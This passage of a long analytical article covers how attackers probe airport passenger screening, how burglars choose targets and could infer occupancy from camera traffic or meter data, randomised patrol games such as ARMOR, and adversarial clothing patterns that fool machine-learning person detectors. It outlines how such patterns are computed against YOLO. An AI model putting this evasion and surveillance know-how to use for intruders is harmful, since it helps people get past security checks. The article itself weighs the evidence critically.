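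Nobody can measure the thresholds of real attackers. Elsewhere in their paper, Martonosi and Barnett assume that these thresholds are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. If that were true here, and trial flights were free, the chance of a successful attack would average about 13% without probing and 32% with it. Discouraging results from trial flights can prevent an attack, but encouraging results can cause one, and which effect is larger depends on the attackers' thresholds.

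### Larger groups

A group has more chances to find someone who scores low. If the system scores its *n* members independently and selects nobody at random, the chance that at least one scores low is 1 − *C*ⁿ. The next table uses the other values from the example. In the last column, the system recognises the members as a group and gives them all the same classification.

| Members | Scored independently, can be deterred | Scored independently, cannot be deterred | Scored alike, can be deterred |
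|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 41% | 32% |
| 2 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| 3 | 63% | 66% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | 75% | 32% |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 32% |

A group that sends someone without probing still has a 41% chance of success. Two independently scored members are therefore enough to make probing worthwhile, even for a group that an unfavorable result would deter. With ten members, the profile has almost no effect, so the outcome depends on basic screening. Martonosi and Barnett's main example has only one attacker, the case where deterrence matters most.

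If the system always classifies members alike, adding members doesn't help the group. Martonosi's thesis treats this as one extreme and independent scoring as the other, and does most of its analysis halfway between them. It notes that group members might share recorded features, such as how they paid for their tickets, but many innocent travellers share them too. Linking members reliably would probably require more personal data. The government had planned to use such data in a successor called CAPPS II, but dropped it in 2004 amid concerns about misuse of criminal records and difficulty getting passenger data from airlines.

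The thesis also differs from *Carnival Booth* in assuming that each passenger has a fixed risk category, an assumption based on a description by a National Research Council committee. This makes probing easier, because a single flight without extra checks proves that someone is low-risk. Under Chakrabarti and Strauss's relative ranking, the group needs several flights to be confident of this.

### Why better basic screening may do more

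Martonosi and Barnett used the same model to ask which improvement would stop the most attackers. Write ε for *p*₂ − *p*₁, the additional detection that the extra search provides. When random selection is rare, the chance of stopping someone who attempts an attack is approximately

*Q* = *p*₁ + *C*ε

Raising *p*₁ by one point while ε stays the same raises *Q* by one point. Raising *C* by one point raises *Q* by only ε of a point, and raising ε by one point raises *Q* by only *C* of a point. Because ε and *C* are both below one, a one-point improvement raises *Q* most when it is made in basic screening, which everyone goes through.

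As a rough illustration, they set *C* at 50%, *p*₁ at 20% and *p*₂ at 50%, which makes *Q* 35%. An airport could raise *Q* to 40% by improving basic screening by 5 percentage points, the additional detection from the extra search by 10, or the profile by about 17.

The first option assumes that the extra search also improves by 5 points. This is reasonable if, for example, new detectors find plastic explosives that neither level of screening could find before. If the extra search could already find them, the new detectors improve detection only for people who avoid that search, and basic screening must improve by 10 points to have the same effect.

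Deterrence makes any of these improvements more valuable. If attackers' thresholds are spread evenly between 25% and 75%, 80% of attackers would go ahead when *Q* is 35%, and the overall chance of a successful attack would be 0.8 × 65% = 52%. When *Q* is 40%, 70% would go ahead and the chance would be 0.7 × 60% = 42%. Raising *Q* by 5 percentage points therefore lowers the chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points.

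Martonosi and Barnett say repeatedly that these inputs are guesses, and they declined to treat the results as policy recommendations. Estimates of *C* alone ranged from 32% for September 11 to 90–96% in a 2003 study. The comparison also ignores cost. Raising detection by five points for every passenger may cost far more than improving a computer profile by 17 points, and an airport with a fixed budget needs to know the gain per dollar.

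Still, Chakrabarti and Strauss reached a similar conclusion from the opposite side of the debate. When they raised the detection rate of basic screening from 25% to 40%, random selection caught 42.8% of attackers instead of 29%. They also pointed out that basic screening is harder to probe. A traveller can learn their own risk status with an empty bag, but to learn whether a scanner would find a weapon, they generally have to bring one, and they risk arrest if it does. (Machine-learning baggage scanners raise further questions of their own.)

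### Risk assessment and random selection today

According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), Secure Flight, the successor to CAPPS II, grew out of checks of passengers' names against a no-fly list and a list of people needing extra screening. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs Secure Flight, also uses risk assessment to decide who can have lighter screening. A review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, covering 2011 to early 2014 found that TSA scored passengers before they reached the airport to identify those who were low-risk for a specific flight. If those scores change much between flights, a trial flight reveals less than Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed.

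TSA combines this with random selection. In a 2022 statement, TSA said Secure Flight randomly excludes a small percentage of eligible travellers from PreCheck, its faster screening programme. According to an archived TSA page from 2013, the agency kept some randomness "to prevent terrorists from gaming the system". The same idea underlies randomised patrols.

In Martonosi and Barnett's formula, these exclusions correspond to *r*, and a small *r* has a small effect. Martonosi's thesis averaged the chance of a successful attack over a wide range of possible values for the other quantities. That average fell from about 38% to 31% when *r* rose from zero to 20%. The average gives every combination of values equal weight, including unlikely ones, so it shows the rough size of the effect but does not predict results at a real airport. Random selection also achieves little if the extra search isn't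 much better than the basic one.

Airports can also withhold feedback by hiding some of their checks. Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended this for any future version of CAPS. Hiding a check is easy with checked luggage, which can be scanned more slowly and in more detail out of the passenger's sight, but they expected it to be much harder with hand luggage and body searches. TSA describes its unpredictable measures as "both seen and unseen".

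## Planning a burglary from observed routines

A burglar can learn a great deal about a building without testing its security. Someone who walks past a house every morning sets off no alarm. The burglar hopes to find a blind spot, a period when the residents are out or the guard is elsewhere.

### How burglars choose a target

The POP Center's police guide *The Problem of Burglary of Single-Family Houses* lists familiarity, occupancy, visibility and accessibility among the main factors in a burglar's choice of house. *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective* (Blevins, Kuhns and Lee, 2012) concludes from earlier research that occupancy is burglars' greatest concern, because they fear injury, arrest and a heavier sentence if they hurt a resident. Most home burglaries therefore happen on weekdays during the day, and most business burglaries happen at night.

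Blevins and colleagues surveyed 422 people in prison for burglary in Kentucky, North Carolina and Ohio. The table shows how many said each factor would deter them.

| Deterrent | Share of burglars |
|---|---|
| Police nearby | 64% |
| Indications of an alarm | 53% |
| Outdoor cameras | 50% |
| Security sign | 25% |
| Outdoor lighting | 16% |
| Neighbourhood watch | 13% |

Fewer than a third said they considered outward signs of absence, such as a full mailbox. This may be because some burglars, according to earlier interviews, check whether anyone is home by ringing the doorbell, with an excuse ready in case somebody answers. Ringing the bell is a low-risk query, because a wrong guess leads only to a short conversation.

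About 60% of the sample said that an alarm would make them look for another target. Excluding the 71 people who didn't answer the question raises the share to about 73%. Security Magazine's *Study Says Convicted Burglars Confirm Value of Alarms, Other Deterrents* (2013) reported that the alarm industry's research foundation had funded the study. The finding agrees with earlier research, but it rests on what prisoners said they would do. Half of those who answered a related question said they would at least sometimes continue a burglary after discovering an alarm.

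The survey's figures on planning are inconsistent. In one set of answers, 12% said they typically planned their burglaries, 41% said they usually acted on the spur of the moment and 37% said it varied, but the report's conclusion puts the spur-of-the-moment group at about two-thirds. The share who gathered information about a target beforehand is 36.5% in one place and just under a third in another. Weeks of observation appear to be rare, since among those who said how long they planned, 59% took less than a day, 19% took one to three days and only about 13% took longer.

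For *How Residential Burglars Choose Targets*, Cromwell, Olson and Avary (1991) rode around a West Texas urban area with 30 active burglars to get closer to what burglars actually do. The burglars re-enacted their past crimes and assessed houses that others in the group had burgled. More than 75% of the re-enacted burglaries were crimes of opportunity. Burglars in prison, or recalling crimes from long ago, tended to make their decisions sound more rational than they had been.

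Prison surveys may overstate how much burglars plan. They could also understate it if careful planners are less likely to get caught, and nobody knows which effect is larger. In interviews published in 1994, Wright and Decker found more preparation than Cromwell and colleagues did. Many of their burglars usually chose targets in advance, relying on people they knew, tips or their own observation, although most admitted sometimes acting on impulse.

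A burglar who finds a good target may come back. Blevins and colleagues cite several studies in which a burglary raised the risk of another, both at the same home and at nearby homes with a similar layout. The burglar can still use what they learned the first time if the residents have changed nothing.

#### Testing the effect of occupancy

*Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars* (van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues, 2020) used a virtual-reality experiment to test how much a single cue changes a burglar's mind, which interviews cannot show. In the experiment, 181 imprisoned burglars and 172 students scouted a simulated neighbourhood. Three-quarters of them encountered a resident talking on the phone in his front garden. Depending on the version, he ignored them, watched them or asked whether he could help.

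On a five-point scale, burglars who saw nobody rated the neighbourhood's attractiveness at 3.55 on average and their chance of getting caught at 2.82. Those who encountered the resident gave average ratings of 3.11 and 3.32. The resident's behaviour made no measurable difference.

The title overstates these results. The burglars said they were almost equally willing to commit a burglary there and then with the resident present (2.81) and without him (2.77). Only two of the ten outcomes tested for burglars showed a clear difference. A simulation cannot reproduce the risk of arrest, so a real resident may have a larger effect.

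The 2020 lockdowns were a much bigger test because they kept millions of people at home. *Initial evidence on the relationship between the coronavirus pandemic and crime* compared burglaries in 11 US cities with statistical forecasts. Residential burglary fell below the forecast in eight cities, but the drop exceeded ordinary variation only in Chicago, Los Angeles and Memphis, where burglaries were around half the number forecast. Burglary of other buildings, many of which were now empty, was above the forecast in ten of the 11 cities.

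We would expect this if burglars look for empty buildings. However, *Exploring the Immediate Effects of COVID-19 Containment Policies on Crime* found no significant change in burglaries in Los Angeles during the first four weeks. If that analysis counted all burglaries together, a fall in break-ins at homes and a rise at businesses could have cancelled out. If so, the lockdowns moved burglary from homes to businesses more than they reduced it.

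### What household devices reveal

A burglar who plans ahead wants to know when a building will be empty, and devices inside the building can reveal this. Encryption hides the pictures from a home security camera but not how much data the camera sends. Many cameras send very little until something moves in front of them.

*A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017) reports a test of a single Nest camera pointed at a white screen, on which a black square moved every two minutes. The movements caused obvious spikes in the camera's network traffic. Anyone who could see that traffic could tell how often something moved and whether the owner was watching the live video.

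*Your Privilege Gives Your Privacy Away*, by Li, Li and colleagues, examined how much such traffic reveals about real customers, using a Chinese camera company's anonymised logs for 211,806 users over one week in April 2018. The assumed attacker can monitor all the traffic entering and leaving a home, as an internet provider can. Paying customers were the most exposed, because only they had a feature that automatically uploaded a video clip whenever the camera detected motion.

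Li and colleagues measured how regular a household was by recording how long its camera uploaded in each hour of the day, smoothing the figures over three hours and calculating how closely each pair of days matched. A score of 1 means every day had the same pattern, and a score near 0 means one day's pattern doesn't help predict another's. About half of the paying customers had enough motion uploads to assess. Of these, 17.4% scored above 0.35, which the researchers treated as strongly predictable.

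They then took the 9,912 paying customers whose cameras had uploaded motion clips on all seven days and used the first four days to predict the last three, hour by hour. They report that the *hit rate*, the share of hours predicted correctly, reached up to 0.75, about three times the figure for live viewing.

That number is less impressive than it looks. If a camera uploads during six hours of the day, a program that always predicts "no upload" is right 75% of the time without using any information about the household. The comparison with live viewing is also puzzling because it implies a hit rate of about 0.25, which is worse than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. Either the predictions for live viewing were systematically wrong, or the researchers calculated the rate somewhat differently from their published definition.

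It is also unclear how many of the predictable cameras were in homes. The most regular customers were those whose cameras uploaded most, around 26 hours of clips in the week. Li and colleagues suspect that the heaviest users of live viewing had cameras in places such as shops, and the same may be true of these customers. A burglar would learn little from a shop's camera traffic, because opening hours are usually posted on the door. In a home, a camera that uploads nothing may mean that everyone is out, but the occupants may also be asleep or in another room.

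A camera could hide its owner's routine by sending data at a constant rate, whether or not anything is moving. This would require roughly 2,000 times as much data for the largest group of active paying customers, whose cameras uploaded about five minutes of clips in the week, but only about six times as much for the heaviest uploaders, who need the protection most.

Li and colleagues also suggested that cameras store clips locally and upload most of the video only when the owner asks for it. They wanted to save bandwidth, since customers never watched 60% of the uploaded video, but the change would also weaken the link between movement and traffic. The link would remain if the camera still sent a short preview whenever it detected movement. They reported the privacy risks to the company and helped it fix them.

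#### Radio signals and electricity

Wi-Fi signals can reveal where people are even when the amount of traffic is hidden. People disturb radio waves as they move around a room, so the signals from a stationary device change when somebody walks past it. *Et Tu Alexa?* (2018) used this effect to detect and locate people from outside the room, in tests in offices and apartments with 31 ordinary devices, including six security cameras. Encryption does not prevent this, because the information is in the signal's strength, not the data it carries. A defence has to disguise the signal itself, for example by adding variation unrelated to anyone's movements.

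*Tracking without Seeing* (2026) goes beyond detecting motion from camera traffic. It uses the encrypted data from several cameras to infer how an object moves and what path it takes. But the method assumes that the observer already knows the cameras' parameters. A company that runs its own cameras would, but a stranger usually would not.

Electricity use can also reveal occupancy, because consumption changes when people come home or cook. *Exploring zero-training algorithms for occupancy detection based on smart meter measurements* (2018) describes ways to detect occupancy so that a smart heating system can decide when to warm a home. The methods need no record of when the residents were actually at home, which makes them convenient for heating companies but would also make them easier for an intruder with access to the readings to use. Reporting one total per day instead of continuous readings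 would remove most of the information about when people are home, but would also make the data useless for controlling the heating.

All of these are demonstrations by researchers. Li and colleagues name burglary as a possible use of camera traffic but report no actual cases. The prison survey dates from 2012, before cheap home cameras were common, so it provides little evidence on whether burglars have since adopted such methods. Most would have little reason to, because intercepting a household's traffic takes skill and access, and a burglar can check whether anyone is home right now by knocking on the door.

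### Committing to a patrol that the attacker can watch

A security manager can't always stop people from watching the guards, but can arrange patrols so that observers learn little. Researchers study this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. In a *security game* of this kind, the defender commits to a patrol policy, and the attacker studies it before picking a target. Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* explains that the security agency has to set up its defences first, and that its adversaries can use surveillance to look for weak spots.

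Suppose one guard has to protect two targets. A successful attack on A costs the defender 3 and one on B costs 1. An attack fails if the guard is there and succeeds if not. If the guard is at A with probability *x*, the expected losses are

loss at A = 3(1 − *x*)

loss at B = *x*

and an attacker who knows *x* will choose whichever is larger.

| Chance that the guard is at A | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | Attacker's best result |
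|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy makes both targets equally attractive. Setting 3(1 − *x*) equal to *x* gives *x* = 3/4 and a loss of 0.75. Keeping the guard at A all the time gives a loss of 1, and splitting the time evenly gives a loss of 1.5, so a careless random policy can be worse than no randomness.

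The defender doesn't have to keep the 75% secret. An attacker who knows the odds still expects only 0.75 from either target, because they don't know where the guard will be on a given day. But if the guard spends three days at A and the fourth at B, in a fixed rotation, an attacker who has noticed the pattern goes to A on the fourth day and gains the full 3. The guard is at A equally often under both policies, so the attacker gains more only because the rotation is predictable.

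With more targets, the best policy may leave some of them unprotected. Suppose we add a third target, C, worth 2. The best policy is then for the guard to spend 60% of the time at A, 40% at C and none at B. The expected loss from an attack is 1.2 at either A or C, and 1 at B. Any time spent at B would raise the loss at A or C. This is hard to explain to the people who work at B, but the calculation holds as long as the values are accurate.

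The attacker may value the targets differently. Suppose there is an even chance that they care only about A. If the guard stays at A, that attacker gains nothing and the other kind gains 1 by going to B, so the average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.75 from randomising. A Bayesian Stackelberg game models this uncertainty by giving each type of attacker a probability. The improvement depends on those probabilities, whereas the 75% policy limits the expected loss to 0.75 whatever the attacker wants.

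### How long the attacker watches

An attacker rarely knows a policy exactly, so they estimate it from a limited number of observations, each of which takes time and may expose them. Suppose the guard always stays at A, and the attacker starts with no idea of the odds. One standard way to estimate the probability that the guard is at A from few observations is to take the number of days the guard was there, add one, and divide by the total number of days observed plus two.

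| Days of watching | Estimated chance that the guard is at A | Apparent value of A | Apparent value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 | A |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Either |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |

An attacker who watches for only one day goes to A and runs into the guard. One who watches for three days goes to B and succeeds. A defender who stays at A therefore loses nothing to the impatient attacker and 1 to the patient one. Staying at A beats the random policy if the chance of facing the impatient attacker is more than one in four. A defender who assumes that every attacker knows everything may give up some protection against those who don't, but one who wrongly assumes that attackers are ignorant loses more.

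A predictable patrol can also be safe enough if learning its pattern takes too much time and risk. An attacker who strikes the four-day rotation on a random day expects to gain 0.75, while one who knows the rotation gains 3, so the knowledge adds 2.25. If it takes eight days of watching to be sure of the pattern, watching is worthwhile only when each day's time and risk amount to a loss of less than about 0.28. Staff who notice and approach people loitering make each day of watching riskier. Against the random policy with 75% of the guard's time at A, an attacker has no reason to watch, because both targets offer the same expected gain.

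That conclusion depends on the attacker having to choose a target before seeing where the guard is. If they can look first and still attack the same day, they always go to the unguarded target. The defender then loses 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 on average with the random policy, but only 1 by keeping the guard at A. An attacker who can also wait will attack on a day when the guard is at B and gain 3. Against such attackers, randomising is worse than keeping the guard at A, and the defender would do better to hide the guard or to move them so often that an observation is out of date before the attacker can use it.

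Most of the burglars whom Cromwell and colleagues studied acted on an opportunity in front of them. A burglar who sees an empty street doesn't need to predict the patrol. Random patrols work better against attackers who have to choose a time and place in advance, perhaps because they need accomplices or equipment.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Terrorists planning an attack on an airport might exploit patterns in its security coverage. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, starts from the problem that security staff cannot cover everything all the time, which allows adversaries to observe such patterns and take advantage of them. Their system, ARMOR, applied a security game to Los Angeles International Airport, which handled 70 to 80 million passengers a year at the time.

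*ARMOR Security for Los Angeles International Airport* (Pita et al., 2008) reports that the airport had used ARMOR since August 2007 to randomise the checkpoints on its access roads and the routes of dog patrols inside its terminals. The program solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game to find the best odds, then produces a schedule from them. Staff can adjust or override a schedule to fit local constraints, such as a dog team being needed elsewhere. This makes the system practical, but if staff always changed schedules in the same way, an observer could learn their habits.

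Airport Technology later reported that TSA was evaluating a prototype of a more sophisticated system, GUARDS, for possible use at hundreds of US airports.

Early press coverage made ARMOR sound simpler than it was. In *Randomness at Airport Security*, Schneier (2007) quoted with approval a *Newsweek* report that described officers pressing a button labelled "Randomize" to make the placement of checkpoints completely unpredictable. Readers of his post asked why anyone needed software when dice would do. Dice would work well for drawing up a daily schedule once somebody had worked out the odds, but finding good odds is hard when there are many places to protect, several possible kinds of attacker and too few officers.

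Another reader objected that an attacker could look around the airport on the day of the attack, see where the patrols were and choose among several prepared plans. This is the same-day problem from the two-target example. It is more serious when checkpoints move slowly and when an attacker needs little time between looking and acting. Randomising by the hour would leave the attacker much less time than randomising by the day.

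Researchers can fairly easily check whether such a system works as software and whether staff use it, and its adoption at a large airport is good evidence of both. They can also compare its schedules with other policies inside the model. In the two-target example, the 75% policy halves the loss, from 1.5 under an even split to 0.75. But this comparison depends on the values assigned to the targets, and it can't detect errors in them. If B were really worth 3, the same as A, the loss would be 2.25 under the 75% policy and still 1.5 under the even split.

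It is much harder to establish whether ARMOR prevented any attacks. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 20 years on average. It would then have about an 86% chance of going three years without one. If a new patrol system halved the risk, that chance would rise to 93%, so three quiet years would be almost as likely without the system as with it. A deterred attacker usually leaves no record, and one who chose another target would not appear in the airport's figures.

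One of Schneier's readers suggested trying the system on police patrols in a small or medium-sized city with good crime statistics, where incidents are common enough to count. Burglary would provide enough cases. The result might not apply to airports, however, because a burglar who acts on impulse may care whether a police car is in sight but not whether its presence was predictable.

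## Hiding from cameras and baggage scanners that use machine learning

Many security cameras now run software that sends an alert when it detects a person or vehicle, so nobody has to watch the screen. To avoid the alert, an intruder could wear or carry an *adversarial pattern*, a printed design computed to make an image model miss or mislabel what is in the image.

### How a person detector draws its boxes

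YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of openly available detectors. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) attacked the second version, YOLOv2, and explained how it works. The model divides an image into a grid of cells of 32 by 32 pixels and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box has a position, a size and an *objectness* score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. It also has a class score for each type of object the model has learned, such as a person or a car.

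A 640-by-640-pixel image has 400 cells and therefore 2,000 candidate boxes. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, then usually merges overlapping ones so that each person has one box.

A detector may find several candidate boxes for the same person. If three of them score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, lowering the highest score to 0.1 does not hide the person, because the other two boxes are still above the threshold. A pattern hides its wearer only if it lowers the score of every box around them below the threshold.

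### Computing a pattern

Thys and colleagues wanted a single pattern that would work on many different people. In simplified form, their program looked for the pattern *P* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*P*) = average [ max *s*(*b*) ] + *αN*(*P*) + *βV*(*P*)

Here *s*(*b*) is the score of box *b* after the program has pasted the pattern onto the people in a photograph. The program averages the highest score from each of many photographs. *N* rises if the pattern contains colours that a printer can't reproduce, and *V* rises if neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The constants *α* and *β* weight these two penalties.

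The program starts with random colours, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect *L*, adjusts the pattern and repeats, leaving the detector unchanged. Each time the program pastes in the pattern, it randomly varies the pattern's angle, size, brightness and contrast and adds noise to prepare it for real conditions. This is a white-box attack because calculating the effect of each pixel requires the model's weights.

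Thys and colleagues tested the results on photographs of pedestrians, using a threshold of 0.4.

| What the program pasted onto each person | Share of people still detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| Pattern that lowers the "person" score | 78% |
| Pattern that lowers both scores multiplied together | 39% |
| Pattern that lowers the objectness score | 26% |

The 100% figure was guaranteed, since the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers. The random noise result matters more, because noise lowered that figure by 13 percentage points just by covering part of the body. About a sixth of the best pattern's effect may therefore be unrelated to its design.

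One of the patterns that lowered both scores resembled a teddy bear. YOLOv2 had been trained to recognize teddy bears, and that class seemed to override "person". Such a pattern should work less well on a model without a teddy bear class, which is one reason to attack the objectness score instead.

All these figures come from patterns pasted into photographs, with the same simulated variation as in training. The researchers also printed a pattern on card and filmed people holding it. They reported that the pattern worked quite well when held in the right place, but they gave no success rate. Their patterns also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

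Attacks on digital images can look even more effective. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that could go anywhere in an image, without touching the objects it was supposed to hide. It reduced YOLO's mean average precision, a combined measure of how many objects a detector finds and how often its boxes are right, from 65.7% to 0.02%. But someone wearing a patch can only change what is in front of the lens, not edit the camera's image directly, and the light, the fabric and the camera all alter the pattern.

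### noRecognition

The most publicised recent attempt to make such patterns practical is noRecognition, a project by Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City. He presented it at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, after a year's work. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* reports that he ran 31.7 million digital tests against 11 computer vision models. Whenever a detector recognised what a pattern covered, a learning program altered the pattern and tried again.

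Paganini (2026) reports a total of 31 million patterns in *Project noRecognition*, but this figure may count tests rather than patterns. If Swearingen tried each pattern once on all 11 models, 31 million tests would mean fewer than three million patterns. Paganini also notes "significant gaps between simulation and real-world use".

Swearingen says he has beaten every model he has tested, one at a time, but he is still looking for one pattern that beats many at once. The most detailed figures are in Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian report on the project's published results. According to the project, a detector gave a person in an ordinary T-shirt a score of 0.89, above the threshold of 0.25, but did not detect a person in a printed garment. The best pattern evaded YOLOv5, a later open model, 90% of the time. Against a detector taken from a real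 security camera, the best pattern worked in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%).

In all of these tests, the project had full access to the models' weights and simulated the printing and filming on a computer. The 61.7% could also be too high because of luck. A pattern that hides its wearer half the time on average has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding in 148 or more cases out of 240, but a search through a million such patterns would find about 200 that did. If the project chose the winner on the same 240 cases, it should expect a lower rate on new ones.

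The patterns' success against models doesn't show that they can fool products. A product may use a modified model, a different threshold or several frames of video, and any of these could expose the wearer. This applies even to the detector taken from a real camera, since it is only one part of that camera. Some press coverage misses this distinction. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that the patterns defeated 11 open-source algorithms, and concludes that they can therefore fool Flock's number-plate cameras, Axon's police body cameras and devices running Clearview AI's face recognition.

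#### The car at Def Con

In the project's public physical test, Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. He says the camera kept its video but the software did not detect a vehicle. TechSpot quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective," but Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* describes the evidence as one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video.

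One silent pass is weak evidence, even if everything happened as Swearingen describes, because cameras also fail on ordinary cars. Jalopnik mentions that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read number plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than noticing a car, so this figure doesn't show how often such a camera misses a whole vehicle, but it does show why a test should include the same car without the pattern. A convincing test would also need many more passes. A pattern that works 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding on 29 passes in a row, so a tester would need at least 29 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that a pattern works more than 90% of the time.

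The demonstration also used a car, while the products on sale are printed clothes. A car's bodywork is rigid, but a sweatshirt folds and stretches as its wearer moves. Each garment in the limited edition also gets its own pattern, so a successful test of one wouldn't show that the next one works. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that by 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for the clothing, against a goal of $5,000.

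Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking his best results.

### Informal tests on people and faces

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed a brightly coloured shirt with the same purpose. He began with a random pattern and repeatedly altered it to lower YOLO's confidence that a person was present. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* quotes his explanation that such models have learned only what humans statistically look like in millions of pictures, not what a human is.

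Outsiders have tested this shirt. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports that when he stood in front of Weckert's camera, the box around him disappeared each time he held up the shirt. A reporter for Gizmodo got the same result with a similar detector that runs in a web browser. The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested other products on a camera that anyone can buy.

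| Test | Target | Who or what was in view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koebler | One camera running YOLO, an open model | The reporter, holding the shirt in front of him | The box disappeared while he held up the shirt |
| Gizmodo | One detector in a web browser | One man in front, passers-by in the background | Boxes around the passers-by but not the man |
| Mozilla Foundation | One off-the-shelf camera | The reviewer, walking past in each product | Several garments avoided an alert; a pair of glasses did not |
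| noRecognition | One Flock camera, a deployed product | One car | No vehicle detected, according to Swearingen |

Koebler's test is more informative than a single pass because he raised and lowered the shirt several times, so he could compare results with and without the pattern. But the test ran on the artist's own equipment, and he gives no distances or angles. Jalopnik and Assodigitale don't give them for the car either.

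Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras near Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin subway station. The police haven't revealed which model those cameras use, and he says he cannot promise the shirt works on them.

Detecting a person and recognising a face are separate tasks, and a pattern designed for one may have no effect on the other. The glasses in Mozilla's test didn't stop the camera from detecting a human, but they did stop an iPhone from recognising its owner, and a colleague's Windows computer failed to recognise him too. The same issue arises with the patterns researchers have computed for face paint. The phone result is hard to extend to street cameras, because a phone examines a cooperative user's face from close up with its own sensors.

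### Why success in a test may not last

A detector gets many chances to find a person walking through a camera's view. If the system sends an alert after a single detection, the pattern has to work every time. The table shows the chance that it does, assuming each view is independent. The first two rates come from simulations by Swearingen's project and by Thys and colleagues.

| Chance that the pattern works in one view | All of 5 views | All of 10 views |
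|---|---|---|
| 61.7% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real video frames aren't independent, because two frames a tenth of a second apart have almost the same light and angle. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, so a ten-second walk might amount to only a handful of separate views. Turning around adds another view, as does a second camera on another wall. In Thys and colleagues' photographs, the pattern failed mostly when it was off-centre on the body, which will happen often if the wearer keeps moving.

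Systems that track people over time make hiding even harder. Once a tracker has found someone, it can estimate where they will be in the next few frames even if the detector misses them. A person wearing a pattern designed to fool the detector therefore has to avoid detection from the moment they come into view. But an operator who wants fewer false alarms may require detections in several consecutive frames before the system sends an alert, and then the pattern can fail occasionally without triggering one.

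The operator also chooses the threshold. A pattern that lowers someone's score from 0.89 to 0.3 hides them from a system set at 0.4 but not from one set at 0.25. Thys and colleagues used one of these thresholds and noRecognition used the other, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

Updates can make a pattern useless. The best-known example is CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up designs that Adam Harvey created in 2010. According to Adam Harvey Studio, the original looks targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, which relied heavily on the dark areas around the eyes, and similar looks would have to exploit new weaknesses to work against modern neural networks. Assodigitale reports that Harvey now warns people that the old looks no longer work. Weckert plans a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

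Operators don't always update their cameras quickly. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli news report, says surveillance companies are expected to retrain their models on these patterns, but that updating millions of installed cameras is complicated and expensive. A pattern could keep working for years on a camera that isn't updated. The wearer couldn't tell whether it was working, because a person detector normally doesn't visibly react to the people it detects.

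Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* (2026) notes that Weckert's shirt makes him stand out to people, whether or not the software detects him. One reader predicted that operators would train their systems to look for such patterns. Another replied that this would produce more false alarms, because the pattern works by resembling something else. The risk of false alarms depends on the pattern. A loud design that resembles nothing else in the street would be fairly easy to add as a separate class, but one that blends in with foliage would cause more false alarms.

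### Privacy and the security objection

Swearingen says he stayed away from a protest because he didn't want cameras to track and identify him. He sees the patterns as a way to opt out. Weckert worries that cameras that detect people lying on the ground could bring the police to someone who is homeless. Mistakes give people another reason to avoid these systems. Cluley writes that police have stopped innocent drivers at gunpoint after Flock cameras matched a plate incorrectly.

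The law gives only partial protection. According to Assodigitale, the European Union has prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement since February 2025, with some exceptions. A camera that detects a person lying down without identifying them appears to fall outside that rule. Swearingen's car left its number plate uncovered because obscuring a plate is illegal, but Cluley says it remains to be seen whether covering the bodywork with a pattern might also become an offence. In the Czech Republic, according to Centrum.cz, no law directly forbids such a wrap, but the owner must register a change of colour within ten days, which would put the disguise on an official record.

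The security objection is that an intruder could wear the same clothing as a protester. Thys and colleagues themselves warned that someone could get past a surveillance camera by holding up a piece of cardboard, and Srugim mentions criminals trying to avoid identification at sensitive sites.

Clothing with a pattern that works only on particular camera models at particular angles is more useful to a well-prepared intruder than to most of the people who buy such clothing for privacy. An intruder may have to avoid just one camera for a minute, and might be able to buy the same model and study it beforehand. The clothing is conspicuous, but that wouldn't matter at an unattended site. A protester may pass dozens of cameras of unknown makes, and a single match could reveal that they were there.

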